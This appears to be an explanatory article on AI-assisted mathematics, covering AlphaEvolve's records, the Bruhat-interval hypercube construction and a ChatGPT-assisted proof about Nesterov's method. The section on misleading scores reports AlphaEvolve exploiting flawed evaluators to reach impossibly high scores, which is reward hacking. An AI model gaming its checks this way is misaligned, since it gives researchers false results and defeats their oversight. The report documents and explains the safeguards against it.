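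"Matched" covers several outcomes. Some problems, such as the Hausdorff–Young inequality, already had a proven answer and served as tests. The best function for that inequality is a bell curve, which the LLM suggested within a couple of rounds, apparently because it recognised the problem. Others were conjectures that the team hoped to disprove, such as Sendov's conjecture about the roots of polynomials. AlphaEvolve found the standard examples but no counterexample, which left the conjecture open. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists it among the questions resolved in 2026.

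The improvements also vary in size. In an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. It reduced the side length of the smallest known cube that can hold 11 cubes of side 1 from about 2.912 to 2.895.

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". This study reports failures more fully than most, because the team included even problems they had tried only briefly. But its totals count problems rather than attempts, so they don't show that some successes came only after AlphaEvolve had failed and the team had given it more help.

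Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. The team measured the cost of the LLM on a problem where the aim is to combine a function with itself, by an operation called convolution, and keep the peak of the result as low as possible. They compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for each token it read and 30 times less for each token it wrote. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. This figure covers only the LLM, not the evaluator's computing time or the mathematicians' work.

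On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. But using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are generally worse. This is plausible because a bad idea does little harm in this system.

### A success and a failure

One of the clearest improvements was on the grid problem, which asks for as many points as possible with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Three equally spaced points on a line also count as one. Charton, Wagner, Williamson and Jordan Ellenberg had found 110 points on a 64 × 64 grid. They suspected that 112 was possible because the best known total doubled from 28 on a 16 × 16 grid to 56 on a 32 × 32 grid. They tried for many months without finding such an arrangement.

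The AlphaEvolve team used the earlier arrangements to write advice for the system. They suggested that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetrical, with two axes that might not cross exactly at the centre, and that most of its points probably lay near the edge. After a few days, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 112 points. A computer can check all 227,920 sets of three points in this arrangement in moments. On a 100 × 100 grid, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 160 to 164, though the team doubts that this is the best possible. The advice came from people who knew the problem well, including Wagner, who had worked on the earlier record.

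AlphaEvolve did badly on a problem of Erdős about lists of +1s and −1s. The goal is to make the list as long as possible while ensuring that certain sums never go above 2 or below −2. These are the sums of the terms from the start of the list, of every second term, of every third term, and so on, stopping at any point. The longest possible list is known to have 1,160 terms. With no advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 before its progress slowed.

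The team then suggested lists that are roughly multiplicative, where, for example, the sixth term is usually the product of the second and third. AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same amount of time, still only a third of the possible length. It scored each list essentially by its length before the first violation. But choices near the start can make a list impossible to extend after hundreds of terms, so a slightly longer list may be no closer to the best one. This is probably partly why the search failed. The team thought it might have helped to suggest a SAT solver, a different kind of software, but did not have time to try it.

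### From a pattern to a checked proof

The team combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google systems to go from a pattern to a computer-checked proof on a problem about Kakeya sets in finite fields. For a prime number p, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a finite field if you add and multiply them as usual but keep only the remainder after dividing by p. Using these numbers as coordinates gives a three-dimensional space of p³ points. A Kakeya set in this space contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find how small such a set can be.

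For p = 5, the space has 125 points. Lines run in 31 directions, and each contains five points. One line in each direction would take 155 points if none of them met, so the lines in a small Kakeya set have to cross as much as possible. AlphaEvolve's construction uses only 53 points.

The team used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. One program gave a Kakeya set of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4. Deep Think, the reasoning system Google had used at the Olympiad, worked out this formula from the program and wrote a proof. The team checked the formula against the actual sizes of the sets for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof then formalized the proof in Lean.

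The mathematical gain was small. AlphaEvolve's construction has the same first two terms as the best earlier one, p³/4 and 7p²/8, and improves only the much smaller remainder. AlphaProof succeeded because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything the proof needed.

The pipeline broke down in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve's construction was very close to one in a published paper. They had not given it the paper, although Gemini may have seen it in training. In five dimensions, they again had to check Deep Think's proof themselves.

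### When the score misleads the search

AlphaEvolve works best when the score can guide it gradually towards a solution. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width, each of which has to touch all the others. If the score simply counted the cylinders that touched, an arrangement that almost worked could score no better than one that was far off. The team instead scored how far each pair was from the right distance. Within two hours, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement that was correct to extremely high precision. Mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders are possible, so the experiment was a test.

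A mistake in the evaluator is much more serious than a mistake by the LLM, because the search will favour any program that exploits it. This happened on a problem about how few triangles a graph can have when it contains a given fraction of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against edges. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines, measured the area underneath and gave smaller areas better scores.

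The true curve, which Alexander Razborov had already worked out, consists of arcs that bulge upwards. A straight line between two points on an arc therefore passes below the curve, through combinations that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the perfect answer. The team noticed the error because they knew the perfect answer. They replaced the straight lines with a rule that never goes below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the right solution.

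On an unsolved problem, such an error could be harder to notice. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve kept proposing jagged functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting the evaluator's approximate method of calculating areas. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns about the same kind of exploit and adds that the system may score higher by ignoring a rule if the penalty for breaking it is too small.

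One safeguard is to check the final construction with a slower, stricter program. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) did this for a bound on how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimization program, and each version ran for about five hours. The researchers then converted the best solution to exact fractions and recalculated the bound, so rounding errors could not affect it.

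Even with a good evaluator, AlphaEvolve has limits. Georgiev and colleagues found that it excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### Does encouragement help?

A hint in the prompt can make a large difference. For a problem related to Kakeya sets, the team wanted to leave as many points as possible out of a plane containing q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out a number that grows like q log q. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately did much better and eventually reached that level. For q = 10,000, q^(3/2) is a million and q log q is about 92,000.

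Sometimes AlphaEvolve needed more than a hint. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, it could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the team gave it code for a known construction, after which it reached 2.6390. The team also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve also worked better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". He said "this seemed to help" and "We don't know why." A caption in the same article is more definite: "Mathematicians have found that AI performs better with encouragement."

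There seems to be no published test of whether encouragement improves AlphaEvolve's results. Georgiev and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of the number of parallel processes and the choice of LLM, but not of encouragement. They also wrote that they got better at prompting over time. If they added encouragement at the same time as better advice, they could easily have credited the encouragement with improvements that came from the advice.

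Researchers have tested encouragement on other tasks. *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which phrases such as "You can do it!" improved the performance of several models, particularly on tasks such as writing poems and summaries. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) compared three kinds of prompt, including encouragement and criticism. All three could improve performance on most tasks, and the best kind depended on the model. If criticism helps too, the benefit may not come from encouragement itself. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models performed better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, and that the wording of a prompt could change what they reported. The correlation between reported motivation and performance does not show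 that encouragement leads to better constructions.

Gómez-Serrano's remark is best read as an experienced user's impression until someone tests it. Someone could do so cheaply on the convolution problem, where beating the record cost a few dollars, by running the same prompt dozens of times with and without the encouraging sentence.

### How much time did AlphaEvolve save?

Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right field might have got any one of the results in a few months. He and his colleagues were not experts in many of these fields, yet they got comparable results "in the span of a day or two". This comparison is an estimate by someone who helped run the study, and nobody timed an expert on the same problems. The isosceles-triangle record alone took a few days of computing.

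The paper gives some evidence that AlphaEvolve can save a lot of time. On a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. The mathematician who set the earlier record had to check hundreds of millions of cases in a search he called a "cumbersome undertaking". The AlphaEvolve team reported that their own work took hours instead of weeks. They believe a clever program written by a person would eventually have found the same construction. AlphaEvolve saved them time because they didn't have to work out which patterns were worth trying.

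Gómez-Serrano also estimated that he now spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. That shows how useful he finds it, but he is not a typical mathematician, because he had worked closely with DeepMind on a system that was not yet public when the article appeared.

### Later work on the same problems

Other researchers soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records, including one for finite sets of whole numbers that have many different differences but few different sums. AlphaEvolve had used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then raised it to 1.173050 and later 1.173077, using methods closer to those behind the 1.14465 bound.

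A second problem about convolution had a longer series of records. The aim is to get a certain ratio as close to 1 as possible, and the record had been 0.88922. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li, working independently, then reached 0.9016 with a standard technique that follows the slope of the score. After seeing this, the AlphaEvolve team ran their experiment for longer. AlphaEvolve arrived at similar techniques and reached 0.961 with a very irregular function made of 50,000 steps. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) started from that function and reached 0.96258 with a program that an LLM had evolved and a person had edited.

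In another case, AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake. The team believed they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results suggested that the true range was slightly larger. The team realised they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved both.

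These results don't show how much of the success is due to the evolutionary method itself. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested much simpler methods on nine of the problems AlphaEvolve had tackled. In one, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for many separate programs and kept the best. In another, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine.

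AlphaEvolve still did better on the other five, sometimes by a wide margin. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, neither simple method got past 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. Their results suggest that on many problems most of the benefit comes from having an LLM write programs and a computer score them, and the rules for choosing parent programs matter less.

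Gideoni and colleagues also found that the way people set up a problem can matter more than the search. One of the nine problems asks how tightly a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into waves, can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they allowed a wider class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Georgiev and colleagues got AlphaEvolve down to 0.3216 by describing the functions in another way, taken from earlier work by mathematicians. But mathematicians had already announced a bound of 0.3102, using a function that may not fit that description.

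## How did AI lead mathematicians to a structure they were not looking for?

Most of AlphaEvolve's records improved a number slightly, but in October 2025 it produced a pattern that mathematicians could explain and then prove for infinitely many cases. They were Jordan Ellenberg from Wisconsin, Nicolás Libedinsky and David Plaza from Chile, José Simental from Mexico and Geordie Williamson from Australia. All five were at Brown University that autumn for a programme on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to study arrangements and counting. Their January 2026 preprint, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026), gives an unusually full account of the experiment.

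### Permutations and Bruhat intervals

A permutation is an ordering of n different things, such as n numbered cards. Three cards have six permutations. An inversion is a pair of cards in which the larger number comes first, so 123 has no inversions and 321 has three.

An arrow goes from one permutation of the cards to another whenever swapping two cards turns the first into the second and increases the number of inversions. In the Bruhat order, one permutation is smaller than another if you can get from the first to the second by following arrows. The Bruhat interval between them consists of those two permutations and every permutation you can pass through on the way.

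Quanta Magazine uses the interval from 213 to 321 as its example. Swapping the 1 and the 3 in 213 gives 231, and swapping the 2 and the 3 gives 312. Both have two inversions, and one more swap turns either into 321. The interval therefore contains four permutations, and its arrows form a square with 213 at the bottom and 321 at the top.

A square is a two-dimensional hypercube. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, one for each string of d zeros and ones, and an edge joins two corners if their strings differ in one digit. The interval from 123 to 321 cannot be a hypercube because it contains all six orderings of three cards, and six is not a power of two.

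Small intervals are usually hypercubes, but large ones rarely are. For seven cards, Ellenberg and colleagues found that 93% of the intervals whose top has three more inversions than the bottom were hypercubes. When the difference was nine, only 64 of 313,063 were, and for differences of ten, eleven and twelve there were none. Someone looking at these numbers might well guess that hypercubes stay small as the deck grows.

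The five mathematicians were trying to find intervals with a large d-invariant, a rough measure of how complex an interval is. A formula by Leonardo Patimo makes this more concrete. You start by colouring some of the arrows that add exactly one inversion. Whenever two coloured arrows meet at a corner of a square, you colour the square's other two sides as well. The d-invariant is roughly the smallest number of arrows you have to colour at the start for all of them to end up coloured.

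The square from 213 to 321 needs two coloured arrows, so d = 2. The larger interval from 123 to 321 also has d = 2, because colouring the two arrows that leave 123 leads to all the others. For a hypercube, d equals the dimension. Because d also appears in algebra and geometry, the five had different reasons for wanting to know how large it can get.

### A ten-dollar search

An exhaustive search found the largest possible d for up to seven cards. For seven cards, it is 9. Beyond that, the number of pairs of permutations grows too fast for an exhaustive search, reaching about 1.6 quadrillion for 11 cards. But a computer can quickly calculate d for any one pair, which makes the problem a good fit for an evaluator.

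The team already had its own construction, which it reported gives d = 2n − 4 when n is even and 2n − 5 when n is odd. (The even formula must fail at n = 6, where it gives 8 but the exhaustive search found a maximum of 7.) The team wanted to know whether anything could give a larger d.

They first tried FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which works in much the same way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Ellenberg, introduced the system. FunSearch's best-known result was on cap sets, which are sets of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before.

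On a related problem, the 2023 team read the winning program and saw that it treated the coordinates very symmetrically. They then searched only for symmetric solutions and got much further. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Ellenberg's remark that FunSearch's solutions were "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers". But reading a program does not always reveal why it succeeds. In the 2026 preprint, Ellenberg and colleagues wrote that they still had no satisfying explanation for why the 512-point set is so large, and that there may not be one.

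For the Bruhat problem they used a version of FunSearch described in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025). It was designed for mathematicians without machine-learning expertise or powerful computers. The LLM was mostly a small, cheap model from the French company Mistral, and all the runs together cost about $10. The starting program returned two unshuffled decks. The LLM was prompted to write short code and make small changes, and to avoid randomness because a program that scores well by luck may not do so again.

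Within half an hour, FunSearch was producing programs whose d was 2n minus a constant for many values of n. One run, scored only on n = 11, reached d = 17. Its program returned three permutations instead of two, and the evaluator ignored the third. The same program reached only 13 for n = 13, but a new run starting from it soon reached 21.

The new run had changed only one of the two permutations, replacing n/3, rounded down, with n/4, rounded down. Both equal 3 for the size on which FunSearch was scoring the program, since 11/3 and 13/4 both round down to 3. The mathematicians tried other starting values by hand, and 3 seemed to be best for every n. With 3 as the starting value, the program gave 2n − 5, which matched their own construction for odd n and fell one short for even n. They did not write out a proof that the program always gives 2n − 5.

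At this point there was little sign of anything better. The mathematicians and the search had reached almost the same number, with permutations that the team considered similar in spirit.

### One night with AlphaEvolve

Ellenberg then asked Adam Wagner at Google DeepMind to try AlphaEvolve. The new, longer prompt included the values 2n − 4 and 2n − 5 as a target, a request for a general construction instead of a search, and the closing words "You got this! I believe in you!!!"

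The team also changed the scoring, this time using generalizer mode and averaging d over every n from 10 to 50. Researchers had often tried this kind of scoring with FunSearch but got weak results.

After several hours, AlphaEvolve had programs that beat 2n − 5 for most n, but d still seemed to grow like 2n. The team let it run overnight. By morning it had found programs for which d grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he remembered "a flurry of emails back and forth that day".

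The run evaluated between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, using two Gemini models. At public prices, the model use alone would have cost about $70.

Much of the winning program did nothing useful. It contained an optimisation routine that the team believes almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions that always chose the same one. But its output followed a simple rule. Each time n doubled, the new d was twice the old d plus the old n. Starting from d = 1 for two cards, this gives 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 for four cards, 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 for eight and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 for sixteen. When n = 2^m, d = m2^(m−1).

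| Number of cards, n | Older formula, 2n − 4 | AlphaEvolve's construction, m2^(m−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The new construction gives no improvement with eight cards and a modest one with sixteen. The difference in growth matters more, because the construction eventually beats any fixed multiple of n.

### Reversing binary digits

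The code was about 50 lines long, but Ellenberg realised that it shrank to about five when n was a power of 2. The remaining lines were a rule for reversing binary digits.

For eight cards, number both the cards and their positions from 0 to 7, and write each position with three binary digits. Position 1 is 001, which reads 100 backwards. That is 4 in binary, so card 4 goes in position 1. Position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, so it gets card 6. The full list is

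0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7.

This is the bottom of the interval. The top is the same list in reverse order:

7 3 5 1 6 2 4 0.

With four cards the rule gives 0213 and 3120, and the whole interval is small enough to check by hand. It consists of the orderings in which the first two positions hold one low card (0 or 1) and one high card (2 or 3). The last two positions then also hold one of each. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify such an ordering:

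- Are the first two cards in increasing order?
- Are the last two cards in increasing order?
- Does 0 come before 1?
- Does 2 come before 3?

Every answer is yes for 0213 and no for 3120. All 16 combinations of answers are possible. Changing one answer from yes to no takes a single swap, which adds one inversion and doesn't change the other answers. For example, swapping the first two cards of 0213 gives 2013. The 16 orderings are therefore the corners of a four-dimensional hypercube.

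For larger powers of 2, a similar condition applies at several scales. With eight cards, each of the four pairs of neighbouring positions must hold one card from 0–3 and one from 4–7. Each half of the deck must also hold exactly one card from each of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. Ellenberg and colleagues call such permutations dyadically well-distributed. With eight cards, it takes 12 yes-or-no questions to identify one, so 2^12 = 4,096 of the 40,320 orderings qualify. With sixteen cards, it takes 32 questions, and about 4.3 billion orderings qualify.

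The team expected a proof to be difficult, because even counting the permutations in a Bruhat interval is usually hard. Here the condition gave them the complete list. They showed that every permutation between the two ends satisfies the condition, that the answers identify each permutation, and that changing one answer always moves one step up or down the order. The argument works for every m, including sizes AlphaEvolve never tried.

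AlphaEvolve produced the permutations but had no part in that proof. Wagner ran it, and the preprint calls his contribution essential, although he is not listed as an author. People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and the prompt, and afterwards removed the dead code, recognised the hypercube and proved the theorem. Within a few days, they understood why the construction worked.

The hypercube is also close to the largest possible. A hypercube of dimension d needs 2^d different permutations, and n cards have only n! permutations. For sixteen cards, this limits the dimension to 44, and the construction reaches 32. Whenever the number of cards is a power of 2, the construction reaches more than half of the limit. Libedinsky (2026), in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, calls the size "essentially optimal", which is a fair description of how fast it grows, but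 nobody has shown that a somewhat larger hypercube is impossible.

### How surprising was the hypercube?

Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that the team had asked the AI "to find something else" and "had not anticipated" that a big hypercube was there. But according to the preprint, the team already suspected that a large d had something to do with large hypercubes. Each Bruhat interval also has a polynomial, whose second coefficient gives d. For 8 and 16 cards, the polynomials were (q − 1)^12 and (q − 1)^32, as they would be for hypercubes. The preprint calls this "very appealing and not completely surprising".

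As far as the authors know, the question of how large these hypercubes can be first appeared in Nathan Reading's 2002 doctoral thesis. Reading's construction has dimension 22 for sixteen cards, and its dimension grows only in proportion to the number of cards. The surprise was that a hypercube could be much larger, and that a simple rule about binary digits picked out exactly the permutations in it.

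Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". The team itself had already found the same pair of permutations for eight cards without AI, but had not noticed that it reversed binary digits. They saw the pattern only when they had a program that also produced the matching pairs for larger decks.

Specialists in another field knew these permutations well. If you plot each card's position against its number, a dyadically well-distributed permutation gives n points spread very evenly over a square. Such sets of points help estimate integrals, including in mathematical finance. Yi-Jun Xiao had counted the permutations in 2002 and found 2^(m2^(m−1)), the number of corners of the hypercube. Apparently nobody had noticed that they form a Bruhat interval.

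The team searched AlphaEvolve's logs for references to this literature, to check whether it had taken the permutations from there, and found none. A keyword search cannot show what Gemini learned in training, so the literature may still have had some influence. The logs did contain references to bit reversal (writing a number's binary digits backwards), which programmers have long used in fast Fourier transforms.

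Libedinsky was impressed by what the model had written while it worked. "If it was a human, it would be an extremely creative human", he told Quanta Magazine. In one passage, the LLM wrote that it would try "something truly outlandish", a "Crazy Ivan" manoeuvre, named after a sharp turn that submarines make in *The Hunt for Red October*. Such language is weak evidence of creativity, since an LLM can describe a bad idea in equally excited terms.

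According to the record of the search, some earlier programs had already produced exactly the right permutations for powers of 2, but they did so badly at other sizes that the final program did not descend from them. Only 16 and 32 are powers of 2 among the 41 sizes from 10 to 50, so excellent results at those two could not make up for the rest. AlphaEvolve later produced the same permutations with a program that also did reasonably well at the other sizes.

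The mathematicians later saw how they could have scored the programs better. The largest possible d never falls as n grows, so they could have credited each program, at every n, with the best d it had reached at that size or any smaller one. The early programs would then have scored highly. This suggests that the LLM could readily produce the idea. Recognising its value was harder, and the evaluator's scores did not reflect that value the first time.

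### What other mathematicians did with it

The result has already led to further work. Each Bruhat interval corresponds to a geometric shape called a Richardson variety, which has an open version and a closed version that includes the boundary. The open version for the large hypercube has an unusually large family of symmetries, and Ellenberg and colleagues asked whether these extend to the closed version. In March, Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett (2026) proved that they do, as part of a more general theorem in *Unexpected toric Richardson varieties*. In September, *Torus actions on compactified braid varieties and polytopality of subword complexes* (2026) extended this to the corresponding symmetries of all Richardson varieties.

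In October, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (Elek, 2026) gave a new proof that the intervals are hypercubes. For four cards, five swaps of neighbouring cards turn 0123 into the top permutation, by way of 1023, 1032, 1302 and 3102. If you can skip swaps, the only way to end at the bottom permutation, 0213, is to make just the third. Always making the third swap and choosing whether to make each of the other four gives 2^4 = 16 different permutations, which make up the whole interval.

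This gives the hypercube value beyond its high score in a computer search. But the follow-up papers are all in closely related areas, and it is too early to tell how widely mathematicians will use the result.

### How much easier have such experiments become?

Williamson had used AI on Bruhat intervals before. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a polynomial from a picture of an interval. They then examined which arrows in the picture had most influenced its predictions. This led Williamson and his collaborators to find a way to split any interval into a hypercube and a smaller interval, and a new formula for the polynomial. They conjectured that a more general version of the formula always works, and checked it on about three million intervals.

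In that project, too, AI pointed to a structure and people had to work out what it was. But someone had to design and train a neural network for the purpose, and then interpret a mass of numbers. According to Williamson's lecture slides, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (2026), the stages of the work took roughly two weeks, two months and seven months. AlphaEvolve's output, by contrast, was a program, which a mathematician who knows Python can read directly.

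Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he can now do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken him two weeks, although "most of the time it doesn't work". If one experiment in 50 succeeds, each success now takes about 17 hours instead of nearly two years, so ideas that were never worth testing become worth trying.

He also warned in the lecture that the experience was "unusual". He said AlphaEvolve typically does a reasonable job for one fixed n, and this was the only case he knew of where it had solved a problem for general n. That claim is a little too strong, because Georgiev and colleagues had already reported general constructions, including the one for Kakeya sets. But those had either matched a known answer or barely improved on one, while the hypercube changed how fast the best known d grows.

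The experiments are easier for some people than for others. In the Plus magazine article *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026), Williamson says that coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, are amazing for people who roughly know what they are doing, but he doubts that they help people who cannot already code. He also says that anyone could do the 2021 work on a laptop, whereas the AlphaEvolve project used significant resources. The $70 bill does not reflect those resources because it covers only the use of models that Google had already built.

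Access was also an obstacle, because the team could run AlphaEvolve only through Wagner. Google has since opened it to outside users, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains how to set up an experiment. In the abstract of his April 2026 talk, *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, Williamson (2026) called the new tools "a genuine paradigm shift" but worried that unequal access to models and computing power threatens "the fundamental democracy of mathematics".

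## How did a mathematician get a correct proof from a chatbot that was usually wrong?

AlphaEvolve could be wrong most of the time and still be useful because a program scored every attempt. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA wanted a proof in ordinary mathematical language, which no evaluator could score, so he looked for the errors in ChatGPT's arguments himself. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. Jang and Ryu (2025) estimated in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect. The rest helped them settle an old question about a method that the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983.

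### Gradient descent and Nesterov's method

Both methods look for the lowest value of a function f of many variables, where the value can be pictured as the height of a landscape. Ryu's problem concerns convex functions, whose landscapes are shaped like bowls. A bowl has no higher dips where a method could get stuck, but its floor may be flat, so more than one point can have the lowest value.

Gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the steepest uphill direction at x, so the rule is

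x_{k+1} = x_k − (1/L)∇f(x_k),

where L is a limit on how quickly the slope can change from place to place. After k steps, the height above the minimum is at most a constant divided by k. Making this guarantee 100 times better therefore takes 100 times as many steps.

Nesterov's method adds momentum. It first continues a little way in the direction of the last step, and then takes a downhill step from there:

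y_k = x_k + ((k − 1)/(k + 2))(x_k − x_{k−1}), followed by x_{k+1} = y_k − (1/L)∇f(y_k).

The fraction multiplying the last step is 0.5 when k = 4, 0.9 when k = 28 and 0.99 when k = 298, so the method relies more and more on momentum. The height above the minimum is now at most a constant divided by k², so making this bound 100 times smaller takes only ten times as many steps.

### Reaching the minimum without settling down

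The 1/k² guarantee already shows that the heights approach the minimum, but nobody had proved that the points x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, which mathematicians call the iterates, settle on one place. Quanta blurred this distinction by writing that Nesterov couldn't prove that his algorithm would "converge to the optimal value".

A function of one variable shows the difference. Let f be 0 between −1 and 1, and half the square of the distance to that interval elsewhere. Suppose the iterates alternate between the two sides, at 1 + 1/k when k is even and −1 − 1/k when k is odd. The value of f at step k is then 1/(2k²), which is 0.005 at k = 10 and 0.00005 at k = 100. These values fit Nesterov's guarantee, but the points never stop jumping from one side to the other.

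Nesterov's method has momentum, so it might conceivably move back and forth forever without settling on one point. This could happen only if the function has more than one lowest point. When a convex function has a single lowest point, any point almost at the minimum height must be close to it. Gradient descent always settles on one point, even when there are many lowest points.

The method is 42 years old, and news reports mistakenly gave the problem the same age. In *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (2025), Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen attribute the conjecture they prove to the mathematician Hedy Attouch and co-authors, about ten years earlier. Specialists had proved it for functions of one variable and for some restricted kinds of function, but Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen call the general case "a widely open problem".

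### Three evenings with ChatGPT

Ryu had seen the models improve over the summer of 2025. He used them to fill gaps in his lecture notes, and sometimes they found a mistake in his reasoning or a simpler proof than his. After the Olympiad results, he read many arguments about whether ChatGPT could do research and decided to find out for himself.

According to OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), he wanted a problem that others had attempted but that was simple enough to have a short proof. He also knew the problem well. In April 2026 he said on OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* that he had spent more than 40 hours failing to solve it without AI.

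He worked with GPT-5 Pro on three consecutive evenings, from his son's bedtime at eight until midnight. He began with a simplified version of the problem in which a point moves smoothly instead of jumping from step to step.

ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, he told Quanta, but the steps before the error were often interesting and sometimes correct. Ryu found each error and added whatever was sound to a growing prompt for the next attempt. He asked the model to develop ideas that looked new to him, even if they were only partly right, and pushed it towards another approach when one seemed exhausted. He went through nearly a dozen approaches this way, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025).

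He also had the model check its own work and found that it did this better in a new chat than in the one that had produced the argument. He said he "more than triple-checked" the final argument himself, and a student verified it before he announced the result on the social network X on 21 October.

The accounts differ on how the proof came together. Jang and Ryu wrote that ChatGPT produced the final argument. According to OpenAI's article, the turning point was the model's suggestion for restructuring the equations, which was "not correct as written". Ryu saw something useful in it and developed it himself, and the article says the model could not assemble the key steps into a complete proof. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote out an argument in the chat after Ryu had repaired the idea, and he then rewrote it for the paper. Either way, someone who could not recognize a useful idea in an incorrect suggestion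 would have missed this one.

The 80% figure is a rough estimate, since Jang and Ryu did not publish a tally. Fewer than one in five arguments may have advanced the proof, because a correct argument doesn't always help.

Ryu's estimates of the time he saved are even rougher. He told OpenAI Academy that ChatGPT made him three to ten times faster at exploring ideas. If so, his 12 hours replaced between 36 and 120 hours of work, or one to three working weeks. On the podcast he guessed "maybe a month". These are one person's guesses about one problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published them, and Ryu had joined its staff by the time he gave the last two. They also leave out the 40 hours of earlier failure, which probably helped him recognise a promising idea.

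Without the model, he may never have spent those extra weeks on the problem. He told OpenAI he would have given up after three days. He kept going because he felt he was covering ground quickly, even though most of its arguments were wrong.

### The proof in continuous time

In the simplified version, the moving point X(t) obeys the equation

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

You can picture X as the position of a ball that starts from rest and rolls through a bowl of liquid. X′ is its velocity and X″ its acceleration. The slope pulls the ball downhill and friction slows it, but the friction, 3/t, weakens with time. The 3 comes from Nesterov's method, where the momentum fraction (k − 1)/(k + 2) equals 1 − 3/(k + 2). Mathematicians already knew that the ball settles down if the friction is r/t with r greater than 3. They could not prove it for r = 3, the case that corresponds to Nesterov's method.

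The proof uses a quantity known as an energy function. Let m be the minimum value of f and let z be any point where f reaches it. Then define

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − m) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|².

This energy never increases. To see why, look at the expression inside the bars. Its derivative is tX″ + 3X′, which the equation of motion turns into −t∇f(X). The derivative of the whole energy then simplifies to

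2t(f(X) − m − ∇f(X)·(X − z)).

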